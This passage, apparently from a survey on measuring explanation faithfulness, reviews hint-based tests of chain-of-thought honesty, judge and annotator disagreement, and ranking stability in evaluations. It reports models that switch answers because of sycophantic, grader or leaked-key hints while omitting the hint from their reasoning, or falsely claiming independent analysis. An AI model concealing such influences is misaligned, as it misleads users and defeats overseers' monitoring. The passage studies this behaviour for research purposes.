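Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model would admit to following an expert's opinion. With the film review, the test would go like this:

1. Ask the model whether the review is positive or negative. It answers "positive".
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to the wrong answer, such as "A professor of film studies thinks the review is negative".
3. Keep the case only if the answer switches to "negative".
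4. Read the chain of thought from the second run and judge whether it acknowledges the hint.

The score is the share of kept cases in which the model acknowledged the hint. Step 3 measures the influence, because the hint is the only difference between the two runs. Step 4 is a judgment about a text, so readers can disagree about it.

In the best-known study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers only 39% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet only 25%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each hint, at settings that minimise random variation. A few answers may still have changed for reasons unrelated to the hints, and repeated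 runs would show how many.

The test also misses the opposite error, in which a model says it followed a hint that had no effect. Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, looked for both errors in three small models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to detect whether a hint had raised the probability of the hinted answer. Another model then judged whether the chain of thought revealed reliance on the hint. When the probe detected an influence, the models acknowledged it in only 23% to 29% of cases. But in 9.0% of all cases, one of the models, Qwen3-8B, said it relied on the hint when the probe detected no influence, compared with 3.7% in which the probe did detect one. The probes were wrong on 9% to 17% of held-out cases, so their errors could explain many of these mismatches.

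Researchers also have to decide which text to read. Reasoning models usually write a long "thinking" text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) took 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the answer and searched both texts for keywords about the hint. The keywords appeared in 88% of the thinking texts but only 33% of the answers. In 55% of cases they appeared only in the thinking text, so a user who saw just the answer would not have known about the hint.

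### Mention and dependence

A judge can ask whether the chain of thought names the hint at all, or whether it presents the hint as a reason for the answer. These are the standards of mention and dependence. Suppose the model that switched to "negative" had written this:

"The professor thinks the review is negative. I read it myself, and it opens by calling the plot thin. An opening complaint usually sets the tone. The review is negative."

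This text passes on mention, because it names the professor's opinion. It fails on dependence, because the model presents the verdict as its own reading of the review. Small changes in wording would change the result:

| Chain of thought | Mention | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| "I would have said positive, but the professor knows more about film, so negative." | Yes | Yes |
| "The professor says negative. Reading it for myself, I agree, because the plot is thin." | Yes | No |
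| "The professor says negative, and the thin plot fits that." | Yes | Unclear |
| "The review opens by calling the plot thin, so it is negative." | No | No |

Annotators could reasonably disagree about the third text. One might take the professor's opinion as the reason and the plot as confirmation, while another might take the plot as the reason.

Judging whether a model mentions a cue leaves less room for this kind of disagreement. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026), a person and an LLM judge each checked 100 texts by medical models for mention of a misleading cue. They agreed on 97 texts, for a kappa of 0.94.

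A judge of dependence can also mistake the reasoning a text presents for what actually happened. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, describes a chain of thought in which a model notes that a professor suggested B, analyses the chemistry and writes that it also arrives at B. Young thinks that the judge, Claude Sonnet 4, took the analysis as evidence that the model had reached B independently, and therefore ruled that the model had not acknowledged the hint as a reason. This is an interpretation, because Sonnet answered only yes or no. If it is correct, Sonnet gave the right verdict for a bad reason. The model had chosen a different answer before it saw the hint, so a judge should distrust its claim to have worked out B independently.

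### Three classifiers and the same answers

Young used 10,276 cases from the 12 models to test how much the score depends on the classifier. In all of them, the model had switched to the hinted answer. Young classified the chains of thought in three ways:

- A keyword detector looked for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and accepted 74.4% of the texts.
- A pipeline used the same keywords, then sent every text without a match to a panel of three LLM judges, who decided by majority. It accepted 82.6%.
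- Claude Sonnet 4 judged every text by itself and accepted 69.7%.

According to Young's companion study, *Lie to Me*, the panel and Sonnet had the same prompt, which asked whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depended on it. The pipeline therefore mixes two standards, because it accepts a text for mentioning the hint and checks for dependence only when no keyword matches.

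| Hint | Cases | Pipeline | Sonnet | Only the pipeline accepted | Only Sonnet accepted | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy: a Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 883 | 2 | 0.06 |
| Consistency: you chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 267 | 52 | 0.11 |
| Metadata: tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 151 | 297 | 0.36 |
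| Grader: the automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 313 | 230 | 0.42 |
| Unethical: this answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 432 | 141 | 0.35 |

For sycophancy hints, the two classifiers disagreed in 885 cases, and in 883 of them only the pipeline classified the reasoning as faithful. This pattern would be expected if the pipeline counted any mention of the hint, while the other classifier required the model to say its answer depended on it. Nearly every model mentioned the professor, but many presented their own analysis as the reason for their answer.

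The low kappa of 0.06 reflects a difference in strictness between the two classifiers. The pipeline accepted 97.3% of texts and Sonnet accepted 53.9%, so they had to disagree often, and the highest possible kappa at those rates is only 0.064. Sonnet accepted almost nothing that the pipeline rejected, so the two were about as consistent with each other as their acceptance rates allowed.

Young attributes the disagreements in general to the difference between mention and dependence, but that cannot explain the 722 cases that only Sonnet accepted, which make up 40% of the 1,791 texts that the panel rejected. The pipeline rejects a text only when no keyword matches and most of the panel votes no, so in each of these cases Sonnet disagreed with the panel about the same prompt. The panel saw at most 4,000 characters of each thinking text, so it may have missed some later acknowledgements.

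Other cases depend on how generously the judge interprets the model's wording. One model wrote that answer D seemed most consistent with "the expected format". According to Young, Sonnet interpreted this as a reference to the metadata. The phrase could easily mean something else.

Both kinds of disagreement affected the ranking of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came 1st under the pipeline, at 98.9%, but 7th under Sonnet, at 68.3%. Sonnet's stricter standard probably explains most of this fall, since Sonnet accepted 96.4% of Qwen's texts about grader hints but only 24.2% of those about sycophancy hints. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from 9th to 3rd, from 71.9% to 81.0%, because Sonnet accepted texts that the panel had rejected. This rise can't be explained by a stricter standard, which would lower the score.

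The keyword detector's results are less certain. Young's breakdown by model averages about 74%, in line with the overall figure, but the breakdown by hint type averages about 82%. The study also has no human labels, so it can show that the classifiers disagree but not which one a careful reader would agree with.

Young asks whether DeepSeek-R1 is 39% faithful or 95%. The model scored 94.8% when the pipeline classified its responses and 74.8% when Sonnet did, so the classifier accounts for those 20 points. The gap between 74.8% and the 39% reported by Chen, Benton and colleagues has several possible causes: Young's hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judges probably applied different criteria.

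### Whether leaving out a hint makes reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to the test itself in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* A model's computation involves many things at once, and a short text has to leave most of them out. They argue that reasoning may omit a hint and be incomplete without being unfaithful, since what it includes may still reflect how the model reached its answer.

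They tested this mainly on three small models, with three kinds of hints. When a model switched its answer, its chain of thought failed to mention the hint at least 80% of the time. They then tested the faithfulness of these chains of thought in other ways. In one test, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for Llama 3.2 3B. In another, they adjusted the model's parameters to make it forget one reasoning step at a time. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the chains of thought they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model forgot it.

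Their most informative experiment measures how much of the hint's effect passes through the chain of thought. They combine questions and chains of thought from runs with and without the hint, and record the probability of the hinted answer. The probabilities below are invented examples for the model that wrote only about the thin plot.

| Question | Chain of thought | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
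| Without the hint | From the run without the hint | 0.10 |
| With the hint | From the run without the hint | 0.30 |
| Without the hint | From the run with the hint | 0.60 |

The direct effect is 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and the indirect effect, through the chain of thought, is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect above zero for all three small models on all three datasets, even though the chains of thought did not mention the professor. The reasoning therefore helped determine the answer instead of merely accompanying one that the hint had already fixed.

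Their argument from repeated sampling is weaker. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated faithful@k, the probability that at least one of k responses mentions the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, when the hint was a professor's opinion, faithful@k approached 0.9 at k = 16. They take the increase with k as a sign that the models' reasoning was incomplete, and their abstract suggests that tight token limits are often the cause. But sampling more responses doesn't raise the token limit for each one, so it doesn't test that explanation.

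The measure also rises whenever a model mentions the hint occasionally. If each response has a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance that at least one of 16 does is 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 0.89. Zaman and Srivastava reply that random mentions would produce similar growth for every kind of hint, but the curves for the other two hints stayed nearly flat in the small models. However, if a model mentions a hint once in a thousand responses, the measure would reach only 0.02 at k = 16, so different base rates could explain both the steep and the flat curves. A user also normally sees only one response, so an acknowledgement in another doesn't help them.

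Their LLM judge was also unreliable. Measured against their own labels, its precision was 36% and its recall 31%, so most of the mentions it reported were false. They repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and the findings held. That check does not cover faithful@k, where each extra response adds another chance of a false mention.

The main reply to the objection is that the test keeps a case only if the hint changed the answer, so a model that leaves the hint out has omitted the reason it chose "negative" over "positive". The thin plot may also have influenced the answer, but it was just as thin when the model answered "positive" without the hint. Some researchers therefore treat incompleteness as one type of unfaithfulness, as in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026). *Faithfulness as Information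 Flow* (2026) describes a model that learned, during training on arithmetic problems with hints, to follow wrong hints more and more often while rarely mentioning them. It calls this a completeness failure.

Some of this dispute is about what to call the omission. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test is a useful measure of what models report, and someone monitoring a model for improper influences needs the model to report them, whatever an omission is called. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) note that omitting decisive information can limit monitoring. They argue that researchers should test separately whether reasoning reflects the model's computation and whether a monitor can detect a particular behaviour. In one of their experiments, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed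 after a hint from an authority. A rule that used only the final answer did equally well, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning helped the monitor.

The objection does reveal a flaw in the mention standard. The model that wrote only about the thin plot left out the hint, but the one that named the professor and then claimed to have read the review "for myself" gave a false account of its decision, and the mention standard scores it higher. A dependence standard fails both, but a yes-or-no verdict doesn't distinguish omission from denial. Researchers could record the difference with three labels: the model presents the hint as a reason, does not mention it, or denies that it mattered.

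### Whether the text shows which steps mattered

A chain of thought can be hundreds of steps long, and judges often have to say which of them mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether the text contains enough information to tell. Like the removal tests on input words, their measure relies on experiments with the model, but they resample the reasoning instead of deleting anything. They define the importance of a step as its advantage:

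A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is everything up to the step, and a is the step itself. V is the chance that the model reaches its original final answer when it continues from s, and Q is the same chance when it continues from s and a together. Du and colleagues estimated each chance by having the model finish its response 50 times. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points.

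In one geometry problem, the model's reasoning twice mentions a possible mistake. At step 220 the possible mistake is in the problem setup, and the probability of the model's final answer doesn't change. At step 305 it is in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rises from about 52% to about 94%. The second step names a specific place to look, and a reader who checked the coordinates would find a wrong sign there, so Du and colleagues exaggerate slightly when they call the two steps indistinguishable from the text alone. But a reader couldn't tell from the sentence itself that the guess was correct.

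Du and colleagues then asked four Qwen models, with up to 32 billion parameters, to rate the advantage of each step. Only about 2% of the steps were consequential, so they scored these judges by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). The labels are noisy because they come from a limited number of samples, so even perfect predictions of the true advantages would score below 1. To estimate this noise ceiling, they used half of the samples to predict the labels computed from the other half.

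The larger judges did better than chance, but the best one reached only a ninth of the ceiling on one set of problems and a sixth on the other. Du and colleagues also trained the same models for the task, and these critics did much better on responses that ended in a wrong answer than on those that ended in a right one. The table covers both sets of problems.

| | Wrong final answer | Right final answer |
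|---|---|---|
| AUPRC of trained critics | 0.18 to 0.32 | 0.065 to 0.10 |
| Noise ceiling for AUPRC | About 0.6 | 0.51 to 0.64 |
| Share of the critics' top 0.5% of steps that were consequential | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Noise ceiling for that share | About 0.6 | 0.56 to 0.72 |

The critics' better results for wrong answers may be partly an artefact, because the consequential step in those responses is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot. For right answers, the critics missed most of the consequential steps, and larger critics did little better than small ones. This suggests that the text contains limited information about which steps mattered.

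The main results come from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, answering mathematics problems with its extended thinking mode turned off. Du and colleagues also report results for thinking mode and for Qwen3-8B. The judges were also far smaller than the best current models. The untrained judges improved with size, so a stronger one might get closer to the ceiling.

Advantage is also only one meaning of "important". Suppose a model can reliably evaluate a logical expression. A step that works out part of the expression is necessary for the proof, but its advantage is zero because the model would have reached the same answer from any point. An annotator who marked that step as important would be right only in the sense that the proof needs it.

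Du and colleagues also combined their measure with a hint test. They ran Qwen3-1.7B, this time in thinking mode, on 100 stories in which most readers thought the author was in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting otherwise. The share of responses containing at least one consequential step fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In one example, the cue had made the answer almost certain before the reasoning began, so even a step that mentioned the cue would have changed nothing.

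This is compatible with the indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava found, because a chain of thought can be redundant while the hint is in the prompt and still influence the answer once the hint is removed. Du and colleagues leave the hint in the prompt, where it can determine the answer whatever the model writes. Zaman and Srivastava remove it and test whether the reasoning can change the answer without it.

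*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (Liu, Zhang and Lei, 2026) measures the gap between presented and actual dependence without planting a hint. The method first identifies which earlier steps are needed to justify each later step and the answer. It then uses the model's probabilities to measure how much information each step takes from the steps needed to justify it (D₂) and how much additional information it takes from the rest of the reasoning (D₁). The unfaithful share is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). If a model mentions the professor and argues only from the plot, but its answer depends heavily on the sentence about the professor, D₁ will be large.

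This requires a person or model to judge which steps are needed to justify a conclusion, instead of whether the reasoning acknowledges an influence. Both quantities also take the question as given, so neither will detect the effect of a hint in the question that influences the answer directly, without passing through the written reasoning.

### How far people agree about reasoning

In *SpatialChain* (Sousa, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026), nine models answered questions about the positions of objects in photographs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the faithfulness of each chain of thought from 0 to 1. Six people then scored 198 of the chains using the same instructions, with two people scoring each chain. "Faithfulness" here means roughly that the reasoning follows the correct spatial relations in the picture. That is closer to source support than to faithfulness to the model, because a chain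 of thought could describe the photograph perfectly without having affected the answer.

The annotators' faithfulness scores had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.443. This measure is 1 when two annotators rank the items in the same order and 0 when their rankings are unrelated.

| Spearman correlation | Faithfulness | Completeness | Correctness of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between two people | 0.443 | 0.416 | 0.673 |
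| Between the judge and one person | 0.488 | 0.551 | 0.655 |
| Between the judge and the people's consensus | 0.574 | 0.643 | 0.679 |

Sousa and colleagues write that agreement between people sets the ceiling for any rater, and that their judge has reached it. The difference between 0.488 and 0.443 is too small to mean much, since each figure has a margin of error of about 0.11. But in their own table, the judge's correlation with the consensus is well above 0.443, so they have set the ceiling too low.

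Suppose each person's score is the true score plus random error. Comparing two people then involves two sets of errors, while comparing one person with a perfect rater involves only one. If the errors are independent and equally large, a perfect rater's correlation with one person would be the square root of the correlation between people, or √0.443 = 0.67. Its correlation with the average of two people would be √(2 × 0.443 / 1.443) = 0.78. The judge's correlations of 0.488 and 0.574 are well below these values, so it matches people about as well as they match each other but could still improve.

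This calculation assumes that each chain of thought has a true score. If people differ because they legitimately expect different things from an explanation, no rater could agree with all of them, and the limit would depend on whose standard the researchers applied. Some of the disagreement in this study arose because the people looked at the photograph, whereas the judge used a list of the objects in it and their relations. In 56 cases the judge gave a low score and the people a high one. Those chains were about as long as the ones the judge scored highly, but mentioned fewer spatial relations (7.7 on average, compared with 10.4). Sousa and colleagues also deliberately chose many borderline cases, which probably lowered the correlations.

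People can agree much better when the question is more specific. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), two annotators classified 500 results from a test that plants errors in a model's reasoning, and their kappa was 0.93. The study's LLM judge matched them on only 74% of the cases it decided. Li and colleagues gave two people the correct answers and had them assess a model's analyses of security flaws. The two people had a kappa of 0.56 with each other, but a jury of three LLM judges had a kappa of only about 0.15 with either of them.

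*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) found a similar gap when two physicians checked an LLM judge's verdicts on 234 answers from a medical model that researchers had secretly steered. The physicians agreed with each other more than with the judge. They disagreed with each other on about 6% of the answers and with the judge on about 18%. Their kappa was 0.78 with each other, but only 0.36 and 0.26 with the judge. The study attributes the lower figures to the small number of positive cases, which can reduce kappa even when raters mostly agree. That alone doesn't explain the gap, because the physicians rated the same answers and still reached 0.78.

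## When disagreement changes scores and rankings

A sceptic could use the disagreement among annotators and judges to argue that faithfulness metrics are nearly worthless:

1. The metric depends on human judgments about evidence.
2. People disagree about those judgments.
3. Their disagreement is not random.
4. Other judgments, just as defensible, would have changed the result.
5. Therefore, we learn little about the model from the result.

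Each premise is true of some metrics and false of others, so the argument has to be checked against a particular metric and dataset.

### Metrics that need no annotators

Some tests of faithfulness to the model avoid the argument because no annotator decides what counts as evidence.

| Metric | Where human judgments about evidence enter |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, removing fixed percentages of words | Nowhere |
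| The same scores, with the number of words taken from human rationales | The number of words removed |
| Advantage of a reasoning step | Nowhere |
| Hint test | Deciding whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint |
| Plausibility | The reference rationale |
| Source support | Every label |

Researchers still make choices in the tests marked "nowhere", such as whether to delete words or replace them, but they can check whether a choice affects the result by running the test both ways, without recruiting annotators. The hint test only partly avoids disagreement, because a person or classifier has to read the reasoning. In Young's study, one model ranked first under one classifier and seventh under another.

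### How skewed labels distort agreement

Evidence that people disagree usually comes from an agreement statistic, which is hard to interpret when almost every item gets the same label. *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package that builds retrieval-augmented systems and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge them. Its faithfulness metric measures source support. The judge splits an answer into statements and decides whether the retrieved passages support each one. To validate the judge, two people independently labelled the same statements. One of the three tests used 175 statements from answers about a policy brief on social media.

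| | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two people | 95.4% | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| Between the judge and the people (average) | 93.1% | −0.010 | 0.926 |

AC1 is an alternative to kappa that assumes less chance agreement when one label dominates. Rehman and colleagues describe the judge's agreement with people as very strong and attribute the low kappa to the rarity of unsupported statements. Two raters who each accept 95% of statements at random will agree on 90.5% of them, and because kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, a few disagreements can lower it sharply. But the two people labelled the same skewed set and reached a kappa of 0.615, so rarity may not fully explain the judge's low kappa.

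The published figures fit only one set of counts. One person rejected 7 statements, and the other rejected those 7 and 8 others. The judge rejected one statement, which both people had accepted. A judge that accepted every statement would have agreed with the people 93.7% of the time, slightly more often than the actual judge did.

The judge found none of the statements that people had identified as unsupported, so the kappa of −0.010 fairly describes its ability to find such statements. The high agreement reflects its separate ability to estimate the overall level of support. The judge's average score was 0.983 and the people's was 0.952, which might be close enough for a rough comparison of systems but doesn't help a reader identify a particular unsupported statement.

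Kappa can also be low when raters agree on almost every statement. In another of the package's tests, one person accepted all 30 statements from the reference answers and the other rejected one, so they agreed on 29. Kappa was still 0, as it always is when one rater uses a single label and the other uses both. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting how many unsupported statements each rater found and how many of these were the same. They could also include more unsupported statements. Rehman and colleagues used only questions that the source could answer, which kept such statements rare.

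### Random and systematic disagreement

If an annotator misses "superb" in the film review through inattention, the next annotator will probably notice it. Random differences like this tend to cancel out over many texts and annotators. Systematic differences recur in the same direction, so adding more texts does not remove them. For example, one annotator may always mark whole phrases while another marks single words.

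Random disagreement lowers correlations by a predictable amount, an effect known as attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the human scores)

Reliability is the share of variation in a set of scores that is not random error. Suppose a metric's true correlation with human judgment is 0.80, its reliability is 0.90, and the reliability of one annotator's scores is 0.50. The observed correlation will be about 0.80 × √(0.90 × 0.50) = 0.54, and a researcher might wrongly reject the metric. Averaging the scores of four such annotators would raise the reliability of the human scores to 0.80 and the observed correlation to 0.68.

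Attenuation may explain part of a result in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), in which three people and three LLM judges rated legal reasoning about human rights cases. On one quality, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the judges but only 0.09 among the people. Each judge's correlation with the average human rating was between 0.16 and 0.33, and the paper concludes that the judges were following a pattern of their own. But if alpha is a rough guide to reliability, the average rating of three such people has a reliability of about 0.23, and even a perfect judge's correlation with that average would be only about √0.23 = 0.48. The judges still fell short of this, but by less than the raw correlations suggest.

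Random error in the human scores rarely changes which of two metrics looks better, because it shrinks both metrics' correlations with those scores by the same factor. With few items, chance can still reverse a close result. Systematic disagreement is more serious, because a larger sample won't remove the bias it introduces.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) shows the difference using 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. These votes are preferences, not judgments about evidence, but the statistical problem is the same. Han and Kim had five LLM judges compare the same answers, then drew repeated samples of 25, 50 or 100 verdicts for each pair of chatbots. They recorded the smallest sample size that picked the voters' overall winner at least 95% of the time. The table covers the 23 pairs with a clear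 winner.

| Source of verdicts | 25 were enough | 50 or 100 were enough | No tested size was enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human votes | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 0 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 3 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 | 1 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Individual votes were noisy, so some pairs needed a larger sample. Enough votes were bound to identify the winner eventually, because votes also determined the winner. Haiku and Flash-Lite were less noisy than the voters and nearly always picked the same chatbot as them. On 16 pairs, Luna favoured the other chatbot or was too evenly split for these samples to identify the voters' choice. Luna also favoured Anthropic's models much more than the voters did. This shows that Luna's choices differ from those of Arena users, but not which choices are better.

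### An example of a reversed ranking

Suppose ten annotators all label the invented film review positive, but everyone in one group marks "acting is superb" and everyone in the other marks "superb", "left" and "smiling". A researcher compares explanation method X, which selects "acting" and "superb", with method Y, which selects "superb" and "smiling".

| Reference | Token F1, method X | Token F1, method Y |
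|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Second group | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Average over five annotators from each group | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Majority of five from each group | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Union | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Majority of six from the first group and four from the second | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Majority of four from the first group and six from the second | 0.40 | 0.80 |

When the groups are equal in size, all three ways of combining the annotators' marks produce a tie, although each annotator's marks favour one method by a wide margin. When the groups are unequal, the majority rationale is the larger group's rationale, so replacing two of the ten annotators could turn a clear win for X into a clear win for Y.

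Differences between groups of annotators can change how methods rank across a whole dataset only if the groups differ in the same way on many texts and the methods also differ in that way. Jakobsen and colleagues found only small differences between demographic groups. Instructions may matter more, since Chiang and Lee found that Integrated Gradient ranked above or below Gradient depending on what they asked annotators to mark.

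The scores would still be meaningful even if the ranking reversed completely. X matches the first group better, which is useful to know if that group will read the explanations. But the researcher can't claim that X is more plausible to people in general, or more faithful to the model.

### Evidence that rankings can survive

The best evidence against the sceptic comes from research on search engines, where people have long disagreed about which documents are relevant. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether this disagreement changed how search systems ranked in NIST's TREC evaluations.

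For the fourth TREC, NIST had 14 assessors provide three independent sets of judgments, one from each topic's original assessor and two from others. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), a later analysis of the same data, the new assessors judged up to 200 documents per topic that the original assessor had called relevant and up to 200 that the original assessor had rejected. The overlap (IOU) between the documents that the original and new assessors called relevant was low, at 0.42 for one set of new judgments and 0.49 for the other. These figures are too high for all the judged documents, because the samples contained most of the relevant documents but only about 14% of the others. The 2012 analysis estimates the true overlaps at 0.30 and 0.35.

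Voorhees then ranked the systems over 48 topics using different combinations of the judgments. The average Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.938, so only about 3% of the pairs of systems changed order. The systems' absolute scores changed with the assessor. NIST reports similar results with other queries, measures and types of assessor, and with group instead of individual opinions. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports a tau of 0.896 and a kappa of 0.52 on data from the sixth TREC, where a participating team made the second set of judgments.

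Several conditions probably kept the rankings stable:

- Each score was an average over many topics, so one assessor's unusual view of a topic had little effect. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) describes a later study in which LLM and reference judgments ranked systems similarly overall but less similarly on individual topics.
- All the systems faced the same assessors, so strict ones lowered everybody's scores.
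- The systems varied widely in quality. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that a large and diverse set of systems makes a high tau easier to achieve, even if the judgments can't separate the best few.
- The assessors' differences mostly did not favour particular systems. The 2012 analysis mentions larger changes in relative scores for searches that involved a lot of manual work. It also cites simulations in which "liberal" assessors disrupted the rankings while "conservative" ones did not.

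*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment under harder conditions, with four grades of relevance instead of two and 43 queries from 2019 that came without any description of what the user wanted. Eight researchers made the new judgments, two for each query. For the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined someone trying to understand what a sibling with the condition might experience. The other imagined a medical reader who wanted only the specific connection between dysarthria and cerebral palsy, and rejected nearly everything.

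Kappa between the new and original judgments was only about 0.3, even after Parry and colleagues reduced the four grades to two. The system rankings under the two sets of judgments still had a tau of 0.88 to 0.90, but systems that used large language models, or learned from them, moved more than others. For example, a system that used GPT-4o to reorder keyword search results fell significantly in the rankings under the new judgments.

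The top of the ranking was also less informative than the high tau suggests. Parry and colleagues scored the new annotators' combined judgments against the original ones, as if the new judgments were a search system's output. The combined judgments scored 0.81 on a measure of the top ten results, while the leading systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored much higher might only be matching the original assessors' opinions more closely.

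Studies that replace the assessors with language models have mostly found stable rankings too. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) used GPT-4o as the assessor and found that tau stayed above 0.9 on two TREC collections. *Judging the Judges* (2025) compared many sets of LLM judgments and found that their kappas varied considerably while their taus fell within a narrow range. Thakur and colleagues' result for source support, a tau above 0.79, fits the same pattern.

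Replacing reference judgments with another person's is not always safer than replacing them with an LLM's. *NormasTCU* (2026) ranked 15 search systems. When systems were scored by the share of relevant documents in their top ten results, rankings based on LLM judgments had a tau of 0.79 to 0.87 with the reference ranking. One human annotator's judgments moved the third-best system to ninth place. That annotator had judged 99 fewer documents than the reference set contained, but another who had judged 87 fewer caused no such change.

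Han and Kim's chatbot rankings were much less stable. The tau between the judge's ranking and the human ranking was 0.89 for Haiku and Flash-Lite, 0.67 for Opus and Sonnet, and 0.17 for Luna. No judge had a kappa above 0.30 with individual votes, so judges with low item-level agreement produced both good rankings and a nearly useless one. Han and Kim caution that with only nine chatbots, random disagreement could have produced any of these taus. Evidence of systematic disagreement therefore has to come from other results, such as Luna's preference for one company's models.

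Voorhees's result shows that disagreement doesn't always make rankings worthless, but it doesn't guarantee that a ranking of explanation methods is stable. Chiang and Lee compared only five methods, which form ten pairs, so swapping two adjacent methods would lower tau by 0.2. Annotators who mark more text can also favour some methods over others, whereas strict assessors at TREC affected all the systems.

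### Agreement with the majority and with individuals

Scores can be misleading even when the ranking is stable. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou et al., 2021) examines classifiers for tasks such as detecting toxic comments, where researchers usually combine several people's labels into one. If six of ten people call a comment toxic, a classifier that labels it toxic is scored as fully correct, although four people think it is wrong.

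Gordon and colleagues wanted to count those four people without counting careless answers. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. In some datasets, people answered the same question more than once, and the researchers use these repeated answers to estimate the chance that an answer differs from the primary label. For other datasets, they approximate this chance from patterns in the answers. They then compare each prediction with every annotator's estimated primary label.

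Classifiers had reached a ROC AUC of 0.95 on a well-known toxicity dataset, meaning they had a 95% chance of scoring a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Gordon and colleagues calculated that even a classifier that predicted every combined label perfectly would score only 0.73 against individual annotators. Correcting for disagreement made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs, where people mostly agree.

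The lower figure measures how many people would accept the classifier's decisions, so it doesn't mean that the classifier makes more mistakes than researchers thought. No single decision can match the judgments of people who disagree. Scores for rationales are limited in the same way, which is why marking only "superb" matches the majority of A, B and C perfectly but averages 0.67 against the three individually.

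### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Most useful when | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adjudication | Annotators overlooked something | Expert time, and the loss of reasonable minority views |
| Tighter criteria | Instructions were vague | Annotators may apply the rules consistently but measure the wrong thing |
| A separate class for unclear cases | The text or source is ambiguous | Annotators can disagree about what is unclear |
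| Keeping each annotator's labels | Groups may differ systematically | More annotators per item, and someone must still decide whose labels count |
| Soft references | Several answers are defensible | Mistakes get some weight, and groups become invisible |
| Reporting ranges | The choice of reference is debatable | Less definite conclusions |

Adjudicators can fix a clear oversight, such as when a TREC assessor missed ages stated in the passage. They should keep the original labels so that others can check whether each change corrected a mistake or overruled a fair reading.

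Tighter criteria can raise agreement quickly, but Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, give a cautionary example. Researchers classifying television programmes by their violence concentrated on getting annotators to agree and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend strict definitions for things anyone can observe, such as word counts, and more reliance on annotators' own understanding for subjective concepts. Evidence for a label falls somewhere between the two. A rule about whether to mark "is" in "acting is superb" does no harm, but e-SNLI's ban on marking the premise of neutral pairs excluded real evidence.

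A separate class for unclear cases, as in VeriGray, stops researchers from forcing a yes or no on sentences like the one about the green jacket. If they leave those cases out of the score, they should report how many each system had. Otherwise, a system that writes vaguely could look better than one that makes clear statements that are sometimes wrong.

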